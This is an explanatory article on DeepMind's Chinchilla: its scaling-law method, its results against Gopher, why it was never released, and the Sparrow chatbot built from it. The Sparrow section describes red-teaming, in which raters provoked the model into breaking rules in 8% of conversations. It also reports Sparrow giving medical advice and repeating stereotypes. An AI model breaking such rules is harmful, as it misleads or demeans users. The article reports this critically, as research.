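# Chinchilla 70B: the language model DeepMind described in 2022 and never released

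## How Chinchilla was trained and how it compared with Gopher

Chinchilla, a large language model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in March 2022 and never released, has 70 billion parameters. That is a quarter as many as Gopher, the model DeepMind had presented a few months earlier. Training each model took about the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test because DeepMind trained it on more than four times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that most large models of the day were too big for their computing budgets and had been trained on too little text. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, named the work an Outstanding Paper under the title *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*.

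A language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. The amount of training data, D, is the number of tokens the model reads in training. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their trained values are called weights. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that the right token typically got a probability of e^-2, or about 13.5%.

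Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. For each token, each parameter is used in roughly two operations (one multiplication and one addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works backward through the model to calculate how to adjust it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, for a total of C ≈ 6ND.

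### How to spend a fixed budget

A developer usually knows beforehand how many chips it has and for how long, and it has only enough compute for one run at full size. With the compute budget C fixed, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. A very small model lacks the capacity to use all that text, and a very large one stops training before it has learned much. The compute-optimal model size N and amount of training text D fall between these extremes, where the loss is lowest for that budget.

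In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), mostly at OpenAI, had already estimated how to divide compute between model size and training data. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along smooth power laws as size, data and compute grow. Such fitted formulas are called scaling laws. Theirs implied that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded this to a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much data, for ten times the compute. (Kaplan and colleagues wrote 5 and 2.) Kaplan and colleagues also advised stopping training well before the loss levels off, and summed up their advice as "Big models may be more important than big data."

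Developers accordingly tripled the size of the largest models in two years but trained them on about the same amount of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, AI21 Labs's Jurassic-1 had 178 billion and Gopher had 280 billion, and all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens. For GPT-3, that was about 1.7 tokens per parameter, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts close to the ratio recommended under Kaplan's law. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

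### Three estimates from more than 400 runs

Hoffmann and colleagues re-examined how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They did more than 400 training runs, with models of under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and datasets of 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

For the first method, the team took a range of model sizes up to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. In each run, the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at every step, fell tenfold over the planned length of that run. The team plotted loss against compute for every run and traced the lower envelope of the curves, which is the lowest loss any run had reached with a given amount of compute. They took the best model size and token count at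 1,500 points along the envelope and fitted power laws relating each to compute. Both exponents came out at 0.50, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens. For the compute used to train Gopher, the fit gives 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

The second method uses only the final loss of each run. The team fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, giving larger models fewer tokens so that every run within a budget used the same compute. They then fitted a parabola to loss against model size for each budget, and its lowest point gave the best size. The best size grew as compute to the power of 0.49, and the projection for Gopher's budget was 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On two other datasets, the exponent was 0.50 for web pages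 and 0.53 for computer code, so the result does not seem to depend on one dataset.

This second method became the most popular of the three, but Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the valley is not exactly a parabola, so the fitted bottom lands a little to one side of the true one. On noise-free data simulated from Chinchilla's published formula, they got the right exponent but a level that was off by about 4% when the model sizes spread widely. The method did worse on the actual Chinchilla data, where its plan for a budget of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP wasted 37.9% of the compute when they judged it by the third method, and 12.5% after they filtered the data for quality.

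For the third method the team fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully foresee what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When this loss is minimised with 6ND held constant, the best model size grows as C to the power β/(α + β), which the paper gives as 0.46. The optimum for Gopher's budget is 40 billion parameters, well below the other two estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to their fitting procedure, which discounted the lowest-compute runs as outliers, and to a slight bend in the data that favours smaller models at high compute. Pearce and Song (2024) report in *Reconciling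 Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that a reanalysis by the research group Epoch AI moved the exponent to 0.51.

For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods gave optimal sizes of 67, 63 and 40 billion parameters. These estimates differ from each other far less than they differ from Gopher's 280 billion. Before training a full-size model, the team also tested the result on a small scale. For 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's law gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and the first method gives 2.86 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

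The data behind the fits has also held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts listed in the Chinchilla paper differ from those implied by the models' listed dimensions by as much as 15.2%. When they refitted the formula with each plausible set of counts, the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla itself was trained at that ratio, with 1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters, and it is the rule of thumb most people took from the paper.

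### Why Kaplan's law favoured larger models

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the learning rate schedule had helped lead Kaplan's team to favor growing the model faster than the data. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every model. The rate rose for 3,000 steps (the warmup) and then declined slowly over a run of about 130 billion tokens. To estimate what a model could do with, say, 5 billion tokens, they used its loss partway through the long run, when the rate was still close to its peak. A model whose schedule ends at 5 billion tokens reaches a lower loss because its updates get smaller towards the end, so Kaplan's method made short training look worse than it is. Hoffmann's team showed that planning the schedule for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one clearly raised the final loss.

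They did not show that the effect was large enough to account for the gap, and it was not. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its peculiarities one at a time, over more than 900 training runs. Their starting exponent for model size was 0.84 on one of two datasets, close to the 0.88 in Kaplan's raw data before a correction for batch size (the number of tokens a model reads between adjustments) brought it to 0.73. Counting the compute of the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup lowered it to 0.60. Matching the decline of the learning rate to the length of each run, the remedy Hoffmann's team had proposed, lowered it only to 0.57. Choosing the batch size and optimiser settings separately for each model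 size brought it to 0.50, with no decline in the learning rate.

The fixed learning-rate schedule did distort Kaplan's results, mostly because of its warmup. The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was at least as long as the ideal training run for the smallest models. Those models had to train on extra data to get past it, which inflated the apparent need for data at small compute budgets. As budgets grew, the need for data therefore seemed to grow slowly and the best model size seemed to grow fast. The later decline in the learning rate mattered less, probably because Kaplan's relevant measurements all came so early in the long run that the rate had barely dropped.

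Pearce and Song reached a compatible conclusion by a different method. Kaplan's team had excluded the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, from its parameter counts. That table is a negligible share of a large model but can be most of a very small one. Starting from Chinchilla's formula, Pearce and Song counted parameters Kaplan's way at Kaplan's model sizes and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 Kaplan's team had published. Hoffmann's recommendation was right, and both explanations are consistent with it, but his team had identified only a small part of why the earlier one was wrong.

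### The two models in the fitted formula

The third method's formula makes it possible to see where Chinchilla's advantage should come from. Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 6ND ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla's 70 billion and 1.4 trillion give about 5.9 × 10^23. Putting both into L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 gives:

| Model | Floor | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
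|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the model raised the loss by 0.031, but training on more text lowered it by 0.088, nearly three times as much. Gopher had been trained on far too little text for its size. Adding parameters could hardly have helped, because almost all of its loss above the achievable minimum came from the shortage of text.

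Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher in this example, by the 6ND estimate. (More detailed counts for Gopher range from 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs in the Chinchilla paper to 6.3 × 10^23 in Gopher's own.) The extra compute explains little of the difference in loss. If Gopher had used 17% more compute to train on more text, it would have seen 350 billion tokens, and the formula would predict a loss of 1.98. The unrounded constants that Pearce and Song quote change the predicted losses slightly, to 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla, but Chinchilla's is still lower.

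Lowering the loss from 1.99 to 1.94 raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.6% to 14.4%, which looks small for such a large change in design. The formula is also quite flat near its minimum. A model of 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, the third method's optimum for Gopher's budget, would have a loss of 1.93. Choosing 70 billion parameters instead therefore barely raised the predicted loss, and Hoffmann and colleagues say they chose the upper end of their range for data and computing efficiency.

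### The test against Gopher

Gopher was a strong baseline. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 152 tasks and reported that it beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of those with comparable results. Gopher was trained on about an eighth of MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of about 10.5 terabytes of web pages, books, news and code. Chinchilla was trained on text from the same collection and has the same basic design. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide.

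Chinchilla's headline result was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, where it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and random guessing would score 25%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the subjects, equally well on two and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. In 2021 a group of 73 forecasters had predicted that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed more than a year early. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested Chinchilla on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual reasoning and language tasks, and it did worse than Gopher on only four.

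| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions, 5 examples given) | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples given) | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, no examples given) | 43.6% | 29.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
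| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla's gains over Gopher are large for factual questions and reading comprehension and small or absent for everyday common sense, which is roughly what one might expect from a model trained on more text but with fewer parameters. The team also tested for toxicity and bias. The toxicity results were close to Gopher's, and the bias results were mixed.

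Within weeks of Chinchilla's announcement, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks. In an April 2022 DeepMind blog post, Hoffmann and colleagues replied that PaLM had used about five times as much compute as Chinchilla. They predicted that this compute would have been better used to train a 140-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, though nobody had trained such a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* later estimated that switching from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 (2019) and 4 at the scale of PaLM.

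Chinchilla also takes less compute to run than Gopher, because the compute needed to produce each token grows with the number of parameters. The scaling law does not include this compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use has reason to train an even smaller model for longer.

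Chinchilla's lead over Gopher supports the scaling law less cleanly than the scores suggest. Because of the cost, DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once, and it had just two comparable models at this scale and none in between. Besides changing the model's size and the amount of data, it gave Chinchilla a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a more precise stored copy of the weights and a slightly different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). In a check on a model of 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and the more precise copy together clearly beat Gopher's set-up. Some of Chinchilla's lead must come from those two changes, and Hoffmann and colleagues do not say how much at full scale. The 400 smaller runs are better evidence for the law, though they stop at 16 billion parameters, and a slight bend in their results suggests that the best model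 size for a large compute budget may be even smaller than the team estimated.

Test questions may also have leaked into the training text. DeepMind had removed documents that overlapped heavily with test sets, but Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include test material that the filter missed. The team warned about this for the tests of plain text prediction, where Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and the question-answering tests, where it thought leakage was less of a concern.

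## What DeepMind withheld and the reasons on record

In the model card in their paper's appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues named "DeepMind researchers" as Chinchilla's intended users and added, "We will not make this model available publicly." They gave no reason in the card, a standard table in which developers describe a model's intended uses, tests and risks. DeepMind had used the same words in its card for Gopher, published in December 2021.

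The team also reused much of the rest of Gopher's card, including the out-of-scope uses, the warning about personal information in the training data and the examples of stereotypes (receptionists as women, sheriffs as men). The team also reported in Chinchilla's card that prompts about some groups lead to more negative or more positive sentences, though the paper's section on bias and toxicity includes no such test. The line about availability may therefore have been standing policy that the team copied, rather than a decision it reached by studying Chinchilla.

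DeepMind never released Chinchilla, so any "release date" of 29 March 2022 in a catalogue of AI models is the date of the paper.

### What DeepMind published and what it kept

| Item | Public? | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | 80 layers, a width of 8,192, and 64 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) in each layer |
| Training settings | Yes | The optimiser, a peak learning rate of 0.0001, and a batch size of 1.5 million tokens that doubled midway |
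| Data mixture | Yes | 45% web pages, 30% books, 10% C4 (a public web collection), 10% news, 4% code, 1% Wikipedia |
| Scaling method | Yes | All three methods, the fitted formula and the dimensions of the models behind it |
| Dataset | No | A description of the sources, their sizes and the filters |
| Code | No | The names of the software libraries and the type of chip |
| Weights | No | Nothing |
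| API access (use through DeepMind's servers) | No | Nothing |

With this information, a well-funded developer could build a model much like Chinchilla but could not reproduce it exactly, mainly because it would lack the training text. That collection, MassiveText, included 4 million books, and DeepMind answered "No" in the datasheet when asked whether it would distribute the collection to third parties. DeepMind also withheld the software that cleaned the text, but it described the rules in enough detail for others to imitate them. One rule dropped any document in which more than 30% of the lines were duplicates.

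The scaling method was much easier to check because Hoffmann and colleagues had repeated their second method on C4, which anyone can download. An outsider with enough chips could run the same experiment on the same text.

### The reasons DeepMind gave

NeurIPS has authors fill in a checklist on reproducibility and ethics. Asked whether they had included the code and data needed to reproduce their main results, Hoffmann and colleagues answered no, because "The code and the data are proprietary", and pointed to their instructions for reproducing the scaling method. That answer suggests a commercial interest in the code and data, but it does not cover the weights. Asked whether they had included any new assets, which include models as well as code and data, they marked the question as not applicable and wrote, "We do not introduce new assets." This is accurate about what they released, although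 they had just trained Chinchilla.

The model cards come closer to a safety reason. In both, DeepMind ruled out generating text "in harmful or deceitful settings" and warned against building applications on the model without further safety and fairness work. The Chinchilla team also said it had considered removing toxic text from the training data but decided against it because such filtering can introduce new biases. All of this concerns how people should use the model, and the same conditions could have applied to a copy lent to a university. They therefore do more to explain why Chinchilla did not become a product than why no outsider could study it.

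DeepMind's fullest argument is in the Gopher paper, which argues that many of a language model's harms are best handled "downstream", once somebody adapts the model to a particular use. Developers rarely train a large model from scratch, so they are slow to correct a mistake made at that stage. What counts as safe also depends on the use. A chatbot should avoid toxic language, but a translation program may have to preserve it. A model that has seen little toxic text is also worse at recognising it.

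Among the downstream measures, the Gopher team listed controlled or staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. The team also accepted a share of the responsibility for safeguards wherever anyone deployed Gopher, partly by influencing those deployments. A developer loses most of that influence once it releases the weights, which is a good reason to withhold them but not to deny everyone access to the model. DeepMind mentioned no later stages of release in either card. The team also conceded that downstream fixes might fail, in which case the mistakes would remain until the next model.

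DeepMind's public statements from the time add little. *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* (Kahn, 2021), published in Fortune, reported that the company had no plans to commercialise Gopher. "That's not the focus right now," said Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research, nearly four months before the Chinchilla paper. He was talking about selling Gopher, not about sharing it with researchers. DeepMind's own announcement that day, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), promised to "remain cautious and thoughtful" and listed 21 risks from language models, including malicious use and leaks of private information, but did not connect any of them to a decision to withhold Gopher.

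None of this explains the decision not to release Chinchilla, and neither the Chinchilla team nor Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, seems to have explained it since. DeepMind most likely kept its large language models in-house by default, out of some mixture of caution and commercial interest, and saw no reason to make an exception.

### Chinchilla's toxicity and bias results

If DeepMind withheld Chinchilla for safety reasons, its own tests might show what the concern was. Hoffmann and colleagues had Chinchilla write 25,000 samples without a prompt and compared them with Gopher's using Perspective API, a classifier that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1.

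DeepMind measured gender bias with Winogender, a set of sentences that each contain an ambiguous pronoun. In one, a librarian helps a child pick out a book because "she" likes to encourage reading, and the model has to work out who "she" is. Some sentences fit the stereotype about who does a job, and others contradict it.

| Measure | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, mean | 0.087 | 0.081 |
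| Toxicity, median | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Toxicity, 95th percentile | 0.238 | 0.230 |
| Pronouns resolved correctly, all | 78.3% | 71.4% |
| Male pronoun, fits the stereotype | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Male pronoun, contradicts it | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| Female pronoun, fits the stereotype | 82.5% | 75.8% |
| Female pronoun, contradicts it | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Neutral pronoun | 84.2% | 75.0% |

Chinchilla's toxicity scores are slightly higher on all three measures. The team called the difference negligible, which seems right because even the 95th percentile is well below 0.5, the point at which the classifier rates a text as more likely toxic than not.

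Chinchilla resolved pronouns more accurately than Gopher in every group, but a model can become more accurate without becoming less biased. A better sign of bias is how much accuracy drops when the right answer contradicts the stereotype. That drop shrank from 9.1 percentage points in Gopher to 5.8 in Chinchilla for female pronouns, but was 17.5 points in both models for male pronouns. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that Chinchilla suffers from bias and toxicity but seems "less affected than Gopher". Their figures support this only for female pronouns, and Chinchilla's measured toxicity was very slightly higher than Gopher's.

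These results give no reason to think Chinchilla was more dangerous than Gopher, but they also do not show that it was safe to release. The team stressed that its tests were not comprehensive, and it did not measure how well Chinchilla could write disinformation or how readily it would repeat personal information from its training data. Those are the harms that a release would have made more likely, and a safety argument for withholding the model would have to rest on them.

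### The dispute over closed models

Like DeepMind, Meta's researchers thought large language models were not ready for general use, but they took this as a reason to let more people examine them. In May 2022, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented a family of Meta models built to match GPT-3. The team released the models of up to 66 billion parameters to everyone and offered the weights of the largest, with 175 billion, on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a non-commercial licence. In their tests, the largest model was more likely than GPT-3 or PaLM to produce toxic text, and they called the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

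Zhang and colleagues objected that closed models kept most researchers from finding out how and why language models work, which slowed progress on robustness, bias and toxicity. They also wanted the wider research community to help decide what counts as harm. Their other argument was environmental. They put the emissions from developing OPT's largest model at 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, against 380 for Gopher and 500 for GPT-3, and every laboratory that has to repeat such a run adds to the total. (Developers count emissions in different ways, so the comparison is rough.)

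Meta's team also published its logbook, which records at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures over two months. Developers usually leave such details out of their papers, and DeepMind's list of settings included no comparable account of what it took to keep the Chinchilla run going.

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) argued more broadly in *BLOOM* that closed development had shut most researchers out of building language models as well as testing them. One consequence was that developers trained most large models mainly on English. Hundreds of researchers had built BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on a French public supercomputer and released it for anyone to download. Its training data covered 46 natural languages, while about 99% of MassiveText, excluding code, was English. Releasing Chinchilla's weights would have answered Meta's objection but only a small part of this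 broader one, because outsiders would still have had no say in what the model learned.

Because DeepMind withheld Chinchilla, outside researchers could not include it in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, which ran 30 models from 12 organisations through the same tests. Ten of the models had open weights, including Google's T5 and UL2, with 11 and 20 billion parameters. Another 17 were available through their developers' servers. The last three were closed, but Anthropic and Microsoft gave the evaluators access to them for the project. HELM lists Chinchilla among the models the evaluators could not get, along with Gopher and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and U-PaLM.

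HELM covered several risks that the Chinchilla team had not measured. The evaluators asked models to write headlines supporting a false claim, such as that COVID-19 is man-made, and social media posts meant to turn religious groups against each other. They also checked whether models would reproduce passages from copyrighted books.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* recommends that developers who do not want to release a model give outsiders access to test it while keeping the weights themselves. This was already practical, since the evaluators ran about 842,000 queries on Anthropic's closed model and Anthropic covered the cost. DeepMind could have allowed the same for Chinchilla, and none of its recorded reasons is an argument against doing so.

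The case for withholding the weights is much stronger. A developer cannot take back weights once others have downloaded them, and anyone who has them can retrain the model and run it unobserved. The HELM evaluators pointed out that disinformation campaigners would value that privacy, and they cited a 2022 demonstration by Kilcher that people who download such models can make them far more toxic. They also thought that a model's usefulness for propaganda depends on its reliability, because a campaign that has to correct most of the model's output gains little over hiring writers. By that reasoning, a better model deserves more caution, and Chinchilla was better than any open-weight model at the time.

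### How much the published method gave away

Withholding the weights slows other developers less when the method is public. In a set of case studies from 2022, a researcher traced how models like GPT-3 had spread and counted nine that came after GPT-3 and before OPT, including Chinchilla. Their developers had all built on published work, changing the size, the language or the training method, and none had made its weights widely accessible. Until May 2022, these models therefore spread mainly through papers. That changed with OPT, because by the researcher's estimate more people soon had access to its weights than had ever built such a model.

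The same researcher estimated that if nobody had published GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it, it would have taken six months for someone else to discover either, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. The researcher also estimated that GPT-3 sped up language-model work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with the same interval. These are one person's judgments, drawn partly from conversations with people in the field, and the intervals allow for almost no effect or a large one. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights either, but Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, confirmed that GPT-3 had given DeepMind a push to build larger models.

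The main obstacle for developers was the cost of compute, which the case studies put at $1 million to $10 million for a model of this class. Compute made up an estimated 87% (64% to 98%) of combined spending on compute and salaries. Chinchilla's method lowered that cost. With the savings that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated, a developer could get the results of a $10 million run for $2.5 million to $6 million.

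The published method helped companies that could already pay for large training runs, including DeepMind's competitors. Releasing the weights would have helped university researchers and small firms that could not pay for such runs, as well as anyone who wanted to misuse the model but had no budget to train one. Withholding the weights makes sense if DeepMind mainly wanted to keep Chinchilla away from careless or malicious users. To slow the development of more powerful models, it would have had to withhold the method instead.

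DeepMind had shown more restraint with Gopher. According to the case studies, the Gopher paper could have been ready nine months before it appeared, and DeepMind delayed it partly to understand the model's harms before others could build a similar one. The date on Gopher's model card is December 2020, a year before publication, while the date on Chinchilla's is March 2022, the same month as its paper. Chinchilla's date may only be when the team wrote the card, but nothing on record suggests that DeepMind held back the scaling method in the same way.

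OpenAI drew more criticism than DeepMind for publishing such methods at all. The case studies call it plausible that OpenAI published GPT-3 and Kaplan's scaling laws earlier than it needed to in order to be first, though the evidence was too thin to be confident. Their advice to developers is to ask whether they are really in a race to publish. This applies at least as well to Chinchilla, since its main result was a way to get a better model for the same money. But publication also let outsiders check and correct the work.

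DeepMind published Chinchilla's size but did not let outsiders use the model. Within about a year, Google did nearly the opposite with PaLM 2. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers on what they disclosed about their main models. It gave Google credit for letting outsiders use PaLM 2 but none for disclosing its size. Only two of the ten developers got credit for disclosing model size. On 30 of the 32 indicators about what goes into building a model, at least five of the ten scored nothing.

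## What DeepMind did with the model in-house

Chinchilla's model card limited its use to DeepMind researchers. Within about a month of the paper, one team had a version that could answer questions about pictures. In September 2022 another team announced Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla. Later projects used the model to study political agreement, faster text generation and the inner workings of large models.

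### How Chinchilla became Sparrow

A language model only continues text, so Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, began by writing a prompt for Chinchilla to continue. The prompt introduced a polite, knowledgeable assistant called Sparrow and gave a sample conversation, in which at one point the user mentions a tingling leg and the assistant recommends seeing a doctor. When a real question comes next, the most likely continuation is an answer in the same style. Chinchilla with this prompt and unchanged weights was the baseline for the rest of the project.

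The team reported that the baseline "produced language we consider harmful only infrequently", or when users provoked it. They therefore took most of their rules about harm from earlier research rather than from failures they had seen. This finding makes it less likely that DeepMind withheld Chinchilla because of how it behaved in ordinary conversation.

A second prompt let the model use web search. Chinchilla wrote a query, and a program sent it to Google and pasted up to 500 characters from a result into the conversation. Chinchilla then wrote its answer with that passage in its input, and the user saw the passage next to the answer.

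Next, the team collected human judgements from paid raters in the UK. In one task, raters read an unfinished conversation with several possible replies, most often four, and picked the best. This produced about 50,000 comparisons, and the team added 23,000 from an earlier project. In the other task, each rater saw one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" or "Do not make statements which are threatening", tried to get the model to break it in conversation, and then recorded whether it had. The team gathered 14,576 of these conversations.

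Raters agreed more often when they judged specific rules about harm than when they judged a single general rule against harmful statements. Their agreement was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters with only the general rule also rarely thought to test for things like financial advice.

The team used the judgements to train two copies of Chinchilla as reward models, which score replies. The preference model predicts which reply raters would choose. The rule model reads a conversation and one rule, then estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. The team retrained only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, so all the copies could share the other 64 and take up less memory.

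To train the chatbot itself, the team first fine-tuned Chinchilla (trained it further) on replies that raters had preferred and on conversations that broke no rule. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote replies, the reward models scored them, and training adjusted the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward was the preference score plus the average rule score, minus penalties for length and bad formatting. Another penalty kept the model close to its starting point, because it might otherwise have learned to repeat one high-scoring reply. Some practice conversations began with questions from people, and others with hostile questions that Chinchilla had written. Sparrow also wrote the user's turns, so conversations could continue without a human.

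In its best-performing form, Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies to each message, four with search evidence and four without, and showed the one with the highest score:

score = e^P / (e^P + e^M) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the reply's preference score, M is the average preference score, and each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. This formula penalizes a single violation fairly lightly. With 23 rules, a reply that has a 1% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the others keeps 82% of its score. A reply that raters would like a lot could therefore rank above the others despite an obvious violation.

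### How much the training helped

Testers trying to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often.

| Measure | Prompted Chinchilla | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the targeted rule when testers tried to make it | roughly three times Sparrow's rate | 8% |
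| Gave evidence when raters thought an answer needed it | 70% | 84% |
| Answer was plausible and the evidence supported it | 70% | 78% |
| Factual answers the team rated fully true (Chinchilla without search) | 44% | 63% |
| Bias score on Winogender | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The 78% covers only answers that came with evidence. Sparrow's gain on this measure was modest, since prompted Chinchilla reached 70% when it could choose whether to search. But Sparrow also gave evidence more often. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of answers with good evidence, among those that needed it, which was about 66% for Sparrow and 49% for prompted Chinchilla.

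Evidence can support a false answer if the web page is wrong, so team members fact-checked 100 conversations with each model. They rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, but warned that anyone looking for errors would find them easily.

Sparrow improved on most rules but not on those about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical or legal advice. To protect raters from upsetting material, the team had collected less data on these rules. Search could also make things worse, because Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to justify giving medical advice or repeating a stereotype.

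Training also increased some kinds of bias. Sparrow had higher bias scores than prompted Chinchilla on both Winogender, the pronoun test DeepMind had used on Chinchilla, and BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. A score of 0 on either test means that a model favours neither stereotyped answers nor answers that contradict them. On ambiguous BBQ questions the right answer is "I don't know", and accuracy fell from 87% to 65% because Sparrow guessed more often. Raters had judged one reply at a time, and a single reply can't reveal that a model favours one group across thousands of answers.

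Chinchilla's smaller size helped make this work practical. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind had to run five models at once, and a model the size of Gopher would have needed about four times the memory. DeepMind also compared Sparrow with GopherCite, an earlier and larger system of its own that answered questions with quotations. Raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time, although Sparrow chose from only four candidate replies and GopherCite from 16. Their answers were supported at similar rates, 54% for Sparrow and 59% for GopherCite.

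### Why Sparrow stayed in-house

DeepMind called Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept". Geoffrey Irving, who helped supervise the project, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". The team's results confirm these flaws, and DeepMind never gave as clear a reason for withholding Chinchilla.

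OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it became famous within weeks. In January 2023, TIME reported that Hassabis was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow that year. DeepMind wanted to work first on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," Hassabis said. Sparrow had been citing sources since September 2022, but only one short passage at a time, and raters had rejected more than a fifth of its answers with evidence.

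Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported in early March that a wider release was still expected that year, but it never came. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public later that month, using a different model. In April it announced that it would merge DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain. After that, Google had little reason to launch a second chatbot.

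Hassabis also revealed to TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the Chinchilla research would be unethical, because less scrupulous companies could use it to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. One reason DeepMind went ahead was that "we weren't the only people to know". Hassabis did not mention any delay in publishing, or say whether the board had discussed releasing the weights. He also complained about "freeloaders", including some governments, who read other people's research without contributing any, and suggested that open publication might soon have to end.

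### Pictures and political disagreements

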